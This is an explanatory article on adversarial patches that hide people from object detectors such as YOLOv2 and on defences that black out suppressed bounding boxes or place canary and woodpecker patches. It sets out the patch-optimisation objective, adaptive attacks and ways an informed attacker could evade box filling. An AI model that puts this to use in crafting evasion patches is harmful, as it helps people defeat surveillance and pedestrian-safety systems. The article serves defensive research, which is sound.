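# Filling bounding boxes and other image regions to defend object detectors against adversarial patches

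## How a patch hides an object, and how changing the image can undo it

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds the objects in a picture and gives each one a bounding box (a rectangle around the supposed object), a class label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. Self-driving vehicles use detectors to find pedestrians, and surveillance systems use them to spot intruders. An adversarial patch is a confined region of the picture, often a printed square, whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make such a model err. A detector can miss a person who holds a suitable patch in front of their body.

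Input-region defences change the image and leave the detector's weights alone. They black out, repaint or mask part of the image, then run the detector again. The aim is to remove the patch while keeping the object. Whether this works depends a good deal on how detectors score their boxes and how attackers train their patches.

### Boxes, scores and thresholds

A detector computes far more boxes than it reports. YOLOv2, a fast detector used in many patch experiments, reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser than the input and predicts five boxes in every cell. A 416 × 416 pixel input therefore produces 845 boxes, most of which contain no object. Each box has a position, a width and height, one score per class, and an objectness score, which is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019, *Fooling automated surveillance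 cameras*). Faster R-CNN, a slower detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, processes roughly 20,000 regions per image.

The detector then drops every box whose score is below a detection threshold. YOLO multiplies objectness by class probability to get the final score, so an object disappears from the output if either number falls far enough. A suppressed box is one that the detector computes but does not report because its score is too low.

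Several of the remaining boxes usually sit on the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes these duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting the boxes that overlap it too much, and then moving on to the next highest-scoring box that remains. (Here, "suppressed box" means one that fell below the threshold, not one of these deleted duplicates.) The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 15,000 pixels and cover 25,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box were 50 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would be only 0.33, and most benchmarks would count the box as wrong.

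Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Average precision (AP) also penalizes false reports. For example, if a detector returns four boxes for a picture of four people, scored 0.95 (right), 0.90 (right), 0.70 (wrong, a coat stand) and 0.60 (right), it has found three of the four people, so recall is 75%. To calculate AP, we go down the list from the highest score and, at each correct box, note what share of the boxes so far are correct. Here the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4. Their sum divided by the number of people is 2.75/4, or about 69 on a scale of 0 to 100. Benchmarks differ a little in how they smooth the calculation. AP@0.5 counts a box as correct only if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Mean AP (mAP) averages AP over the object classes.

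Suppose a patch lowers the second person's score from 0.90 to 0.20. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector drops the box, recall falls to 50% and AP falls to 42. If the benchmark sets the threshold at 0.001, the box stays on the list, but further down, and AP is 60. An AP measured at a very low threshold therefore counts boxes that a working camera system would never show. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, measured the same unattacked detector, YOLOv3, at an mAP of 55.4, 50.3 and 40.9 with thresholds of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5, the last being the default for real-time use.

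### Making a patch

Write x for the original image, δ for the patch, and m for a mask that is 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. The attacked image is

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

A patch replaces only the pixels it covers. Older adversarial examples changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice, which is hard to do to a street scene. A patch changes few pixels, but the attacker can set them to any valid colour and print the result.

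To find δ, the attacker freezes the detector's weights and adjusts the patch's pixels by gradient descent so as to minimise

average over images x and placements t of [ score of the object in x' ] + λ·(roughness of δ)

Here t stands for a random position, size, rotation or brightness, and the mask m changes with t. Averaging over many images and placements yields one patch that works in scenes the attacker has never photographed. The roughness term penalises abrupt colour changes, and λ sets its weight.

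Thys and colleagues used this method to hide people from YOLOv2. They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians, rotated the current version of the patch by up to 20 degrees, varied its size, noise, brightness and contrast, and pasted it at a fixed spot on each person detected. Then they ran the detector again and changed the patch's pixels to lower the highest objectness score in the image. Another term in the loss kept the colours printable. The finished patch was about 40 cm square, small enough to carry on a piece of cardboard.

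At a threshold of 0.4, the best patch cut recall to 26.46%. Recall without a patch was 100% by construction, because Thys and colleagues used the detector's own boxes on the unpatched pictures as the truth. The fairer comparison is with a square of random noise in the same place, which left recall at 87.14%. Recall also depended heavily on what the attacker chose to minimise. A patch trained to minimise the "person" class score alone left recall at 77.58%. One trained to minimise the product of class score and objectness left it at 39.31% and came to look like a teddy bear, both to the detector and to the human eye.

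The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) trained patterns against several detectors at once and measured how well they transferred to other detectors, on posters and on clothes. These results and detectors are old, but the method still works. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) made new patches for eleven detectors with thirteen attack methods. Without a defence, person AP@0.5 was 33.89 under patches of the Thys design. Susceptibility varied widely between detectors. Averaged over the hiding patches, undefended AP was 65.14 for YOLOv7 and 4.56 for DDETR.

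All of these are hiding attacks, which make the detector miss an object that is present. In an appearing attack, the detector reports an object that is absent, such as a stop sign, typically because the patch has that object's features. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built both kinds in *Seeing isn't Believing* and reported that they worked at distances from 1 to 25 metres. A defender who looks for suppressed boxes may miss an appearing attack, because it raises a score and need not suppress any box.

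DPatch, introduced in *DPATCH* by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), combines the two. It is a 40 × 40 pixel square in the corner of the image, and its targeted form is meant to make the detector report the patch itself as an object and miss everything else. Liu and colleagues claimed that it reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10 to below 1 and that of YOLO from 65.7 to below 1. In their tables, however, the untargeted patch leaves Faster R-CNN at 2.90, and the per-class figures for YOLO average about 3.4, although its mAP is listed as 0.

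The bigger problem with DPatch is that it can't be printed, because, as Lee and Kolter pointed out, its training never limited the pixels to valid colours. With that limit imposed, DPatch only lowered YOLOv3's score from 55.4 to 39.6. Their own patch, trained directly to raise the detector's error on the real objects, lowered it to 13.8 under the same conditions. They suspected that the DPatch objective is too easy to satisfy, because the detector can recognise the patch with high confidence and still find the other objects.

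Patches also lose effectiveness when they are printed. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) used a drone to film a Jeep with a patch four feet square on its roof and other patches on the ground along its route, and found no frame in which the patches worked as intended. Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches with a phone and found that AP under attack rose from about 60 to 85 as the distance grew to 9 metres. Digital results are best read as what an attacker could achieve with perfect printing and favourable camera conditions.

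### Why a small patch reaches large and distant boxes

A piece of cardboard covers only part of a person, and a corner patch covers no part of any object. Both can work because a detector's score for a box also depends on pixels outside the box. Fast detectors process the whole image in one pass, and in a deep network the output for each location draws on an area that can span the entire image. This is useful during training because boats, for example, tend to appear on water, and a detector that has learned the connection will score boats better. But it also lets an attacker change an object's score by altering pixels outside the object.

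Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, tested this with remote patches, which lie outside the bounding box of the object they affect. They put a 100 × 100 patch in the top-left corner of 416 × 416 images, covering under 6% of the area, and used only images where it touched no object of the attacked class. They also discarded any false detections at the patch, so that only missed objects could lower the score. Patches optimised for each image lowered YOLOv2's mAP from 76.04 to 55.42. With a white square in the same corner, mAP was 76.33, and with random noise it was 76.20.

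One of their side experiments strongly supports this explanation. They rebuilt the later layers of YOLOv2 so that each output drew on a much smaller area of the image, and the patch stopped working. mAP was 59.55 without the patch and 59.57 with it. But the unmodified detector had scored 76.85 on the same clean images, so limiting context lowered mAP by about 17 points, a loss few users would accept.

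A patch's influence fades with distance. When Lee and Kolter held a printed patch in front of a webcam, they had to enlarge it to disable far-off detections, and it failed against objects the detector scored with enough confidence. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) treats both the patch's placement and its printed pattern as part of the attack.

### Filling a region and running the detector again

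If a patch lowers an object's score only while the patch's pixels are in the image, removing them should restore the score. A defender can do this without retraining anything. Mitsubishi Electric's *Security and Privacy Technologies for Safe and Secure Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one version, which runs the detector, blacks out the suppressed boxes one at a time, runs the detector on each blacked-out image, and combines the results with those from the original.

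In most input-region defences, the defender chooses a region, fills it or places a test pattern in it, runs the detector on the altered image, and combines the outputs. The designs differ mainly in how they choose the region. Some use a separate network trained to find patches, some look for areas with unusual image statistics, and some mask the image so systematically that the defence can be proved to work for certain objects (a certified defence). How the defender fills the region seems to matter less. Zheng and colleagues found that simple methods such as black filling generally do well.

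Any such design has to fill a region that covers the patch, leave enough of the object visible for the detector to find it, and use a fill that doesn't itself cause errors.

The defender may not need to cover the whole patch. Mitsubishi Electric reports that a patch loses its effect when the black-out covers part of it. This is plausible for a pattern optimised as a whole, but it is not guaranteed for every patch. Filling a region that misses the patch does not help, however well the defender fills it.

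Control experiments from 2019 give a rough idea of how much detection a defence can recover by filling a patch. If a defender located the Thys patch perfectly and blacked it out, a square would still cover the person's torso, much like the noise square that left recall at 87.14%. So about 13 points of recall may be unrecoverable whatever the defence does. The outlook is better for a patch away from the object, since Saha's white square in an empty corner did not reduce detection performance. A patch that covers most of a small object is harder to handle, because a correct fill removes the object along with the attack.

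Filling causes errors mostly when the defender picks the wrong region. PAD, a 2024 defence that segments out suspicious areas, did well on digital images in the 2025 benchmark, but many other defences overtook it on photographs of printed patches. Zheng and colleagues looked at its masks and found that it tended to mistake people for patches, so it removed the person as well as the patch. Running the detector on several altered pictures carries a different risk. If the defender accepts every box found in any of them, each additional picture adds another chance of a false detection, and detection can get worse even in a scene with no patch.

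### What the attacker knows

A defence can look excellent or useless depending on how much the attacker knows. The weakest attacker has no inside knowledge of the detector or the defence, and can only reuse a patch made for another model or submit images and observe the scores. A stronger attacker has the detector's weights and trains a patch against them, but doesn't know about the defence. The strongest attacker has full knowledge of both the detector and the defence, and trains a patch against the two together.

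That last case is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attack constructed after the defender has completely specified the defence. The attacker is restricted only by the threat model (here, for example, the size and number of patches). If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack again.

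An adaptive attacker lowers the object's score in f(D(x')), where f is the detector and D is the defence, instead of in f(x'), as an ordinary attacker does. Saha and colleagues attacked two simple defences this way. Blurring the image raised mAP under attack from 56.24 to 71.53, but a new patch trained with the blur in the training loop lowered it to 53.25. They also trained a network to recognise patched images, and it was right 98.27% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 5.54% against patches trained to fool both it and the detector, and these patches hid objects almost as effectively as the old ones (mAP 57.66).

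The same thing had happened earlier with image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for spotting manipulated images. One caught 98.5% of the attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it, and none when the attacker did. Carlini and Wagner regard the unaware attacker as the minimum test, which any defence should pass trivially. Passing it shows only that the defence stops attackers who don't know about it, and a defender can't count on that ignorance once the method is published.

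Adaptive attacks are also easier to claim than to do well. An input-region defence makes discrete choices, such as which box to fill, and gradients do not flow easily through them. An attacker who picks the obvious objective may therefore fail where a better objective would succeed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but not hard enough. *PBCAT* (2025), which proposes retraining the detector instead, reports that defences that mask or suppress suspected patches are also weak against strong adaptive attacks.

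## Filling the boxes that fell below the threshold

Yoshihiro Koseki, a researcher at Mitsubishi Electric's Information Technology R&D Center, developed the company's method of blacking out suppressed boxes. When a patch hides a person, the detector usually still computes a box around that person, and perhaps other boxes nearby. Koseki's method uses these boxes as hints about where the patch might be.

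### From an alarm to a repair

The idea began as a way to detect attacks. *Defense against Adversarial Examples on Object Detection using Score Values* (Koseki, 2022) used the boxes whose scores had fallen below the threshold to infer the patch's position, painted over that position, and judged whether the image was under attack. Painting probably helps because covering a patch can make a new object appear among the detections, which covering part of an ordinary photograph seldom does.

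Suppressed boxes are weak evidence of an attack, because every clean photograph has hundreds of them. Most lie on empty road or wall and have scores near zero, and a few lie on things that look slightly like a person, such as a coat on a hook. The defender needs some further sign that an attack lowered a particular box's score.

Koseki tested the alarm on the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of photographs of people, and reported that it did "sufficiently better than random classification". Beating random classification is a low standard for a security alarm, because attacks are rare. As an invented example, suppose a camera takes 100,000 pictures a day, 10 of which contain a patch, and the alarm catches 90% of attacks but also goes off on 5% of clean pictures. The operator would get 9 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones each day, so they would soon stop checking the alarms.

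Repairing the output avoids part of this problem because the defender doesn't have to decide whether an attack is under way. The defender fills boxes in every picture, and this harms a clean picture only if the filling creates a false detection. Koseki (2023), in *On the Defense Method for Adversarial Examples Patch Attack against Object Detection*, filled the suppressed boxes to cancel the patch's effect. A two-page paper, *Defending Against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Object Detection Through Bounding Box Filling*, followed at an IEEE consumer electronics conference in 2024.

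The algorithm seems to have changed little between the last two papers. Mitsubishi Electric described it in a Japanese technical report in August 2024, citing the 2023 paper. The English version, from March 2025, cites the IEEE paper for the same steps.

### The procedure

1. Run the detector on the image as it arrives, and keep every box whose score is at or above the threshold.
2. Collect the suppressed boxes. Call their number k.
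3. Make k copies of the image. In each copy, black out one suppressed box and leave the rest of the picture alone.
4. Run the detector on every copy.
5. Merge the results from the copies with the results from the original image.

In the notation used earlier, x' is the attacked image. Let mᵢ be a mask that is 1 inside suppressed box i and 0 elsewhere. Black pixels have the value zero, so the i-th copy is

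Fᵢ(x') = (1 − mᵢ)·x'

The detector runs once on the original and once on each copy, which makes k + 1 runs.

Two of these steps leave choices open. Mitsubishi Electric calls the last step "integration processing" and does not define it. The simplest version would pool all the reported boxes and apply non-maximum suppression, so that a person found in four copies counts once. A stricter version might accept a new object only if it is detected in two or more copies. That would reduce false detections but lose any object that only one fill can recover.

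The defender must also choose which suppressed boxes to fill. Taken literally, the description covers all of them, which for YOLOv2 could mean more than 800 copies of a single picture. Any practical version needs a minimum score, below which the defender ignores a box, or a cap on the number of boxes. This choice determines much of the computation the defence requires, and how easily an attacker can get around it.

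### Why a hidden object still has a box

*We Can Always Catch You* (2021) describes how every grid cell in YOLO predicts a fixed number of boxes, so a patch can lower a box's score but can't reduce the number of boxes. YOLOv2 outputs 845 boxes, each with a position and a score, whatever the image shows.

The positions often stay usable because, in an ordinary hiding attack, the attacker trains the patch only to lower a score, not to move the box. The patch may still shift the box somewhat, since scores and positions come from the same internal features.

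An ordinary attacker also gains nothing by pushing the score far below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a person at 0.22 is as invisible as a person at 0.01. The shape of the scoring function slows the attacker down as well. YOLOv2 computes objectness as

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the network's raw output. The slope of this function is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.02 at a score of 0.02. An attack that minimises s by gradient descent therefore gets roughly a thirteenth of the push at the lower score. Many boxes will stop somewhere between zero and the threshold. The defender can't count on this, because an attacker can choose a different loss and keep going.

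The method suits two-stage detectors less well. Faster R-CNN first ranks candidate regions and passes only the top-ranked ones to the classification stage. If a patch lowers a region's rank far enough, the final output contains no box for the object, even below the threshold. A defender could collect boxes from the earlier stage instead, but the list would be much longer.

### An example with three boxes

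The numbers in this example are made up. A person in a photo takes up an area 80 pixels wide and 240 high. Without a patch, the detector scores the person at 0.92. When the person holds a 60 × 60 pixel patch against their chest, the score falls to 0.22. The threshold is 0.5, so the detector does not report the person.

Assume that three suppressed boxes lie above the defender's floor. One surrounds the whole person and scores 0.22. Another, 80 pixels wide and 90 high, surrounds the torso and scores 0.15. The last surrounds a litter bin across the street and scores 0.24. The defender makes three copies and gets these results:

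| Box filled | Share of patch covered | Share of person outside the fill | Person's score | Person reported? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None (original image) | 0% | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| Whole body | 100% | 0% | 0.02 | No |
| Torso | 100% | 62.5% | 0.71 | Yes |
| Litter bin | 0% | 100% | 0.22 | No |

Filling the whole-body box removes both the patch and the person. Filling the torso box removes the patch but leaves the head and legs, which are enough for this imaginary detector to score the person at 0.71. Filling the litter bin's box doesn't help the detector find the person. After four runs of the detector, the merged output contains one person.

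When the torso is filled with black, the person's score rises above 0.5, while the litter bin's score stays low in every copy, so only the person enters the output. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would recover the person without any extra runs, but the detector would also report the bin, which has the higher score of the two before filling. It would make similar mistakes in every clean picture.

The example also shows that the highest-scoring box on the person may be the least useful one to fill. Detectors learn to draw boxes that fit whole objects, so the box that fits the person best will often score highest, and filling it erases the person. A defender who saved time by filling only the highest-scoring suppressed box on each object would fail in this example.

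Non-maximum suppression can cause the same failure by accident. A defender might use it to shorten the list of boxes before filling, deleting any box whose IoU with a higher-scoring box is above 0.5. The torso box covers 7,200 of the person's 19,200 pixels, so its IoU with the whole-body box is 0.375 and it is kept. A torso box 130 pixels high would have an IoU of 0.54, so suppression would delete it and the defender would lose the only fill that works.

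Filling a whole-body box can still help the detector find someone else. If a patch hides both the person carrying it and a bystander from the detector, blacking out the carrier's whole body removes the patch and leaves the bystander untouched. The detector then finds the bystander but misses the carrier.

Even a successful fill may produce a poor box. The detector might draw the new box from head to foot, across the black rectangle, or around the legs alone. The legs in this example are 110 pixels high, so a box around them has an IoU of 0.46 with the true box. AP@0.5 would count that as an error, although for a car that has to brake it would be much better than no detection. Results for this kind of defence can therefore differ depending on whether the tester measures AP or checks whether any box is on the person.

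### When filling works

Let s(·) be the object's score in a given image, meaning the highest score of any box that has the right label and sits on the object. Let τ be the detection threshold. The attack has succeeded against the bare detector, so s(x') < τ. Filling recovers the object if

max over i = 1, …, k of s(Fᵢ(x')) ≥ τ

The detector has to score the object at or above the threshold in at least one filled copy. The other copies can all fail, as long as the merging step accepts an object found in only one copy.

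That can happen only if the detector outputs a box near the patch that scores below the detection threshold but above the defender's floor. Otherwise, the defender has no filled copy to test.

One of those boxes must also cover enough of the patch, and how much is enough will vary from patch to patch. If the torso box in the example covered only two-thirds of the patch, the person's score might recover fully, partly or hardly at all.

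The same box must also leave enough of the object visible for the detector to recognise it. A larger box is more likely to cover the whole patch, but also more likely to erase the object. In the example, a fill that matched the patch exactly would leave 81% of the person visible, while the torso box leaves 62.5%. The detector does not fit its boxes to the patch, so the defence depends on one of them happening to cover enough of the patch while leaving enough of the object visible.

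Such a box probably exists fairly often, because YOLOv2's five boxes per cell have different shapes and several cells lie over a person's torso. Some patches also resemble objects, like the teddy-bear pattern that Thys and colleagues obtained, and the detector may draw a low-scoring box around them. But there may still be no box of the right size in the right place.

Small objects leave much less room for error. If the person in the example were 13 × 40 pixels, the torso would be only 15 pixels high. A box that was off by five pixels in each direction, an ordinary error for a detector, would also cover the head or miss much of the patch. A defence that does well on people close to the camera could therefore do much worse on people far away.

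### What an informed attacker would have to achieve

An attacker who knows about box filling has to keep the object's score below τ in the original image and in all k filled copies at once:

s(x') < τ and s(Fᵢ(x')) < τ for every i

This is harder, and for some copies the attacker has no direct control over the outcome. Recall that the attacked image is x' = (1 − m)·x + m·δ, where δ is the patch and m marks the pixels it covers. If box i covers the whole patch, then mᵢ is 1 wherever m is 1, every term containing δ vanishes, and

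Fᵢ(x') = (1 − mᵢ)·x

Filling the box erases the attacker's colours, so the filled copy is identical to one made by blacking out the same box in a clean photograph. If the detector can recognise the person with that box blacked out, changing the patch's pattern cannot prevent it from doing so in that copy.

But the attacker can influence whether that copy exists, because the defender gets the list of boxes by running the detector on the attacked image, where the patch can affect them. An adaptive attacker could succeed if no box covering the patch scores above the defender's floor, or if the boxes that do are so large that filling them erases the object. If the defender fills only a fixed number of boxes, the attacker could also succeed by making irrelevant boxes outrank the useful one.

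This is the main structural weakness of box filling. A defence that masked fixed positions, whatever the detector computed, would not give the attacker this influence. ObjectSeeker works that way, masking large parts of the image from every side.

The attacker can also use more than one patch. If two patches are each strong enough to hide the object alone, the detector still misses it in a copy where only one of them is blacked out. The defender could fill boxes in pairs, but 30 suppressed boxes make 435 pairs, which would add 435 runs to the original 31.

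Researchers at Mitsubishi Electric have studied attacks of this kind against ObjectSeeker. *Object Seek-and-Hide* (Oonishi and Nakai, 2024) found that several remote patches greatly weaken it, and *Adversarial Background* (Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues) spreads the adversarial pattern over the entire scene. Box filling would probably have trouble with both attacks, since it blacks out one box at a time and works only if that removes the attack.

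Only testing can show how much harder the task is in practice for an attacker who knows the method, and Mitsubishi Electric describes no test against such an attacker. The extra conditions might force the attacker to accept a weaker or larger patch. They might also make little difference, if some more training lets a patch push every nearby box's score close to zero.

### False reports and running time

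The defence runs on every picture, and nearly all pictures are clean. If the merging step only adds new boxes to the original results, filling can remove a correct detection only when a new, badly placed box displaces a good one during non-maximum suppression, which is rare. The greater danger is that filling adds detections of objects that aren't there.

A black rectangle is an unusual thing to find in a street scene. It may look to the detector like a screen, a doorway or a car window, or it may cut an object so that the visible part resembles something else. Suppose each filled copy of a clean picture has a 1% chance of producing a false report, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false report is then

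1 − 0.99^k

which is 3% for three boxes, 26% for thirty, and more than 99% if the defender fills all 845. Real copies of one picture share most of their pixels, so their errors will tend to coincide and the true figures should be lower. Still, the number of fills matters a great deal. A high floor keeps k small and the clean output tidy, but it gives the attacker an easier target, because the patch only has to push the useful box below that floor.

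Running time grows with k in the same way. If each run takes 10 milliseconds, the total is 40 milliseconds with three suppressed boxes and 310 with thirty. A car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre in 40 milliseconds and more than four metres in 310. Filling all the boxes YOLOv2 computes would take more than eight seconds per picture.

A processor with enough memory can avoid some of this delay by running the copies in parallel, since they don't depend on one another. Detection then takes two rounds instead of k + 1. The total computation stays the same, which matters for a camera with a small chip. Crowded scenes are the slowest because they contain more half-hidden people, and therefore more suppressed boxes worth filling, so a system with a fixed time limit has to plan for them.

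The method is easy to install, with no patch-finding network to train. But it needs access to the boxes below the threshold, which a finished product may discard without making them available.

### Attacks outside its reach

Box filling only covers boxes that scored below the threshold, so it doesn't stop appearing attacks, in which a patch makes the detector report an object that doesn't exist. If the patch creates a false stop sign, the sign's box scores above the threshold, so it isn't filled and the merging step keeps it in the final output.

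Reversing the rule doesn't solve this. If a defender blacked out each reported box and discarded any object that disappeared, they would discard real objects, such as stop signs, along with false ones, because the evidence for each lies inside its box.

DPatch-type attacks aim to make the detector report the patch and miss everything else. The detector may therefore draw a box that fits the patch almost perfectly, and filling that box would be the ideal repair. But the box has a high score, so a method that fills only suppressed boxes will leave it unfilled. The defender could fill the reported boxes too, which would take one more run per box.

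A defender who follows Mitsubishi Electric's description can also miss some suppressed boxes, because it applies the threshold to the objectness score alone, while YOLO drops boxes based on objectness multiplied by class probability. If a patch leaves a person's objectness at 0.90 but lowers the "person" probability to 0.30, the product is 0.27 and YOLO drops the box, but a defender who looks only for low objectness would miss it. Applying the threshold to the product instead fixes this. The attack is weak anyway, judging by the patch that Thys and colleagues trained against the class score alone.

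### How well does it work?

Very little public evidence shows how well this method works. In the abstract of the 2023 paper, Koseki describes it as effective on the INRIA Person Dataset but gives no detection rate. Mitsubishi Electric's two technical reports explain the mechanism but include no measurements, such as recall with and without the defence, the number of false reports on clean images, or running time. Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark does not include box filling, so it can't be used to compare the method with other defences.

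A rough calculation shows which measurements would matter most. Let r be the recall under attack without a defence. Let a be the share of hidden people for whom the detector leaves a usable suppressed box, and b the share of those whom the detector finds after the fill. Recall with the defence is then

r + (1 − r)·a·b

Thys and colleagues measured a recall of 26% with their best patch and 87% with a square of noise in its place, which can serve as r and b. This value of b is optimistic, because filling a suppressed box will often cover more of the person than the patch did. With these values, recall rises to about 78% if 80% of the hidden people have a usable box, and to 45% if only 30% do.

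So the value of the defence depends heavily on a, which an adaptive attacker would try to reduce. The other factor, b, is easy to estimate. A full fill removes every trace of the patch, so a tester can black out torso-sized boxes in clean photographs and count how often the detector still finds the person. Measuring a requires real patches, several detectors and an attacker who trains against the box list.

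Other defenders use suppressed boxes without needing one of them to fit the patch. Some run the detector at a low threshold only to shortlist areas, then search these for unnatural texture. Others place a known test object beside a suppressed box and check whether the detector still detects it.

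## Placing test patches near suppressed boxes

Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, also start from suppressed boxes, but they paste small squares called defensive patches near them instead of blacking out part of the picture. They then run the detector again. One kind of patch, the canary, is a picture of an animal or other object that the detector should find. If the detector misses it, an adversarial patch is probably interfering. The other kind, the woodpecker, is a pattern trained to weaken the adversarial patch so that a hidden person reappears. A missed canary or a reappearing person sets off an alarm.

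The work first appeared as a preprint in 2023. The version published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025 has many more tests, and the figures below come from it unless stated otherwise.

### Where the patches go

The defender runs the detector once and keeps the suppressed boxes that might contain an object of the protected class, such as a person, and that score above a minimum. For YOLOv2, these boxes have an objectness score between 0.05 and 0.5. YOLOv8 has no objectness score, so the defender uses boxes with a class score between 0.05 and 0.25. The defender merges overlapping boxes into one larger box if that box also scores above the minimum. The defender then places the defensive patch at the centre of the box, or 30 pixels above, below, left or right of it. If no box qualifies, the defence treats the picture as clean and stops.

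To choose the floor for YOLOv2, Feng and colleagues scored candidate values on 100 attacked pictures and 100 clean ones. They gave a point for each hidden person with a suppressed box above the floor, another if that box had an IoU above 0.5 with the person's true box, and another for each clean picture with no suppressed box above the floor around a person. A floor of 0.05 scored 285 points out of an apparent maximum of 300, so at most 15 of the 100 hidden people lacked such a box. Faster R-CNN did worse, with 114 points out of 150 at its best floor, as expected from a detector that discards many regions early.

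This is also encouraging for box filling, but only to a limited extent. A box with a high IoU fits the whole person, which makes it ideal for deciding where to put a canary but often useless as a region to black out.

### Training the canary and the woodpecker

A canary has to be easy to detect in a clean picture and hard to detect near an adversarial patch. Feng and colleagues begin with an ordinary picture of something rare in surveillance footage, such as a zebra, an elephant or a giraffe. They paste it into pairs of pictures, one clean and one attacked, and adjust its pixels to minimise

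2 · (canary's detection loss in clean pictures) − (canary's detection loss in attacked pictures)

The detection loss is the error used to train the detector. It is low when the detector finds the canary, labels it correctly and draws the box in the right place. The minus sign rewards a canary that the detector misses in attacked pictures. The factor of 2 puts more weight on clean pictures, because a canary that is too fragile would cause constant false alarms.

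The woodpecker starts as random noise. Its training minimises

(real objects' detection loss in clean pictures) + (real objects' detection loss in attacked pictures)

where the "real objects" are whatever the detector found before anyone added the adversarial patch. The trained pattern helps the detector find those objects again.

Training needs few examples. For YOLOv2 and YOLOv8, 120 attacked pictures and 120 clean ones were enough, and only 16 were used for Faster R-CNN. The detector's weights stay fixed. But each defensive patch is made for one detector, one position and, preferably, one class of object. When Feng and colleagues used a canary trained for people to protect bicycles, its F1 score (explained below) fell from 0.920 to 0.786.

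The woodpecker may not work simply by covering part of the adversarial patch. In one example, Feng and colleagues replaced it with blank, black, grey and noise blocks, and none of them made the detector find the person again, as the woodpecker had. In another, the woodpecker worked without touching the adversarial patch. These results seem to conflict with Mitsubishi Electric's claim that blacking out part of a patch cancels its effect. But a few illustrations can't settle the question, and placing a small block beside a patch is a weaker test than filling a box that covers it.

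### Combining the verdicts

The defender can use either kind of patch alone. With canaries, they put one at every qualifying box in a single copy of the picture and raise an alarm if the detector misses any of them. With woodpeckers, they compare the detections before and after adding the patches and raise an alarm if a new person appears.

In the combined mode, the defender tests with the canary first. If the detector misses it, the defender raises an alarm and stops. Otherwise, the defender adds a woodpecker to a second copy of the image and looks for newly detected people. An attack has to get past both checks, but a mistake in either one produces a false alarm.

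The detector runs at most three times, however many suppressed boxes there are, whereas box filling needs an extra run for each box. If no alarm goes off, the system reports the detections from the original picture, so a defensive patch that covers a real object doesn't affect the output.

### How often the alarm is right

Feng and colleagues tested the defence on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv2, YOLOv4, YOLOR and YOLOv8. They used four attacks: the Thys patch, a repeating texture called TC-EGA, patches made to look natural, and a camouflage pattern (UPC) that can make a detector label a person as a dog. The test set had 6,800 digital attacks, 1,960 photographs of people holding printed patches, and 6,071 distinct clean pictures. They trained the defensive patches against only one attack per detector, so most of the test attacks were new to the defence.

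They report F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (here, the share of attacks that set off an alarm):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an alarm is tested on 100 attacked and 100 clean pictures, and goes off on 90 of the attacked ones and 5 of the clean ones. Its precision is 0.947, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.923. An alarm that went off on all 200 pictures would still have an F1 of 0.667.

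Over the whole test set, F1 was 0.948 for the canary, 0.885 for the woodpecker and 0.964 for both together. The combined score barely fell on unfamiliar attacks, from 0.961 to 0.947. The weakest results were on Faster R-CNN, where the combined score on one set of digital attacks was 0.828.

The size of the defensive patch matters a great deal on some detectors. These are F1 scores from the smaller validation set used to choose the size, with sizes in pixels:

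| Detector | Defensive patch | 20 × 20 | 60 × 60 | 120 × 120 | 200 × 200 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faster R-CNN | Canary | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.883 | 0.303 |
| Faster R-CNN | Woodpecker | 0.271 | 0.568 | 0.848 | 0.620 |
| YOLOv2 | Canary | 0.897 | 0.962 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| YOLOv2 | Woodpecker | 0.485 | 0.906 | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| YOLOv4 | Canary | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.039 | 0.295 |
| YOLOv4 | Woodpecker | 0.786 | 0.841 | 0.800 | 0.438 |
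| YOLOR | Canary | 0.935 | 0.939 | 0.949 | 0.924 |
| YOLOR | Woodpecker | 0.504 | 0.786 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| YOLOv8 | Canary | 0.880 | 0.961 | 0.925 | 0.715 |
| YOLOv8 | Woodpecker | 0.726 | 0.817 | 0.865 | 0.846 |

The 0.039 for YOLOv4 means the canary caught almost no attacks. Perhaps a zebra that large is so easy to detect that an adversarial patch can't hide it. A defender who applies this method to a new detector has to repeat the search for a good size.

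On photographs of printed patches, the combined F1 was at least 0.995 in every test, better than on digital pictures. This is probably due as much to the photographs as to the defence. In the 2023 version, Feng and colleagues list a precision of 1.000 on such photographs for every defence they tried, including two older ones that missed many attacks. None of the defences raised a false alarm, so the clean photographs must have been easy to recognise as clean.

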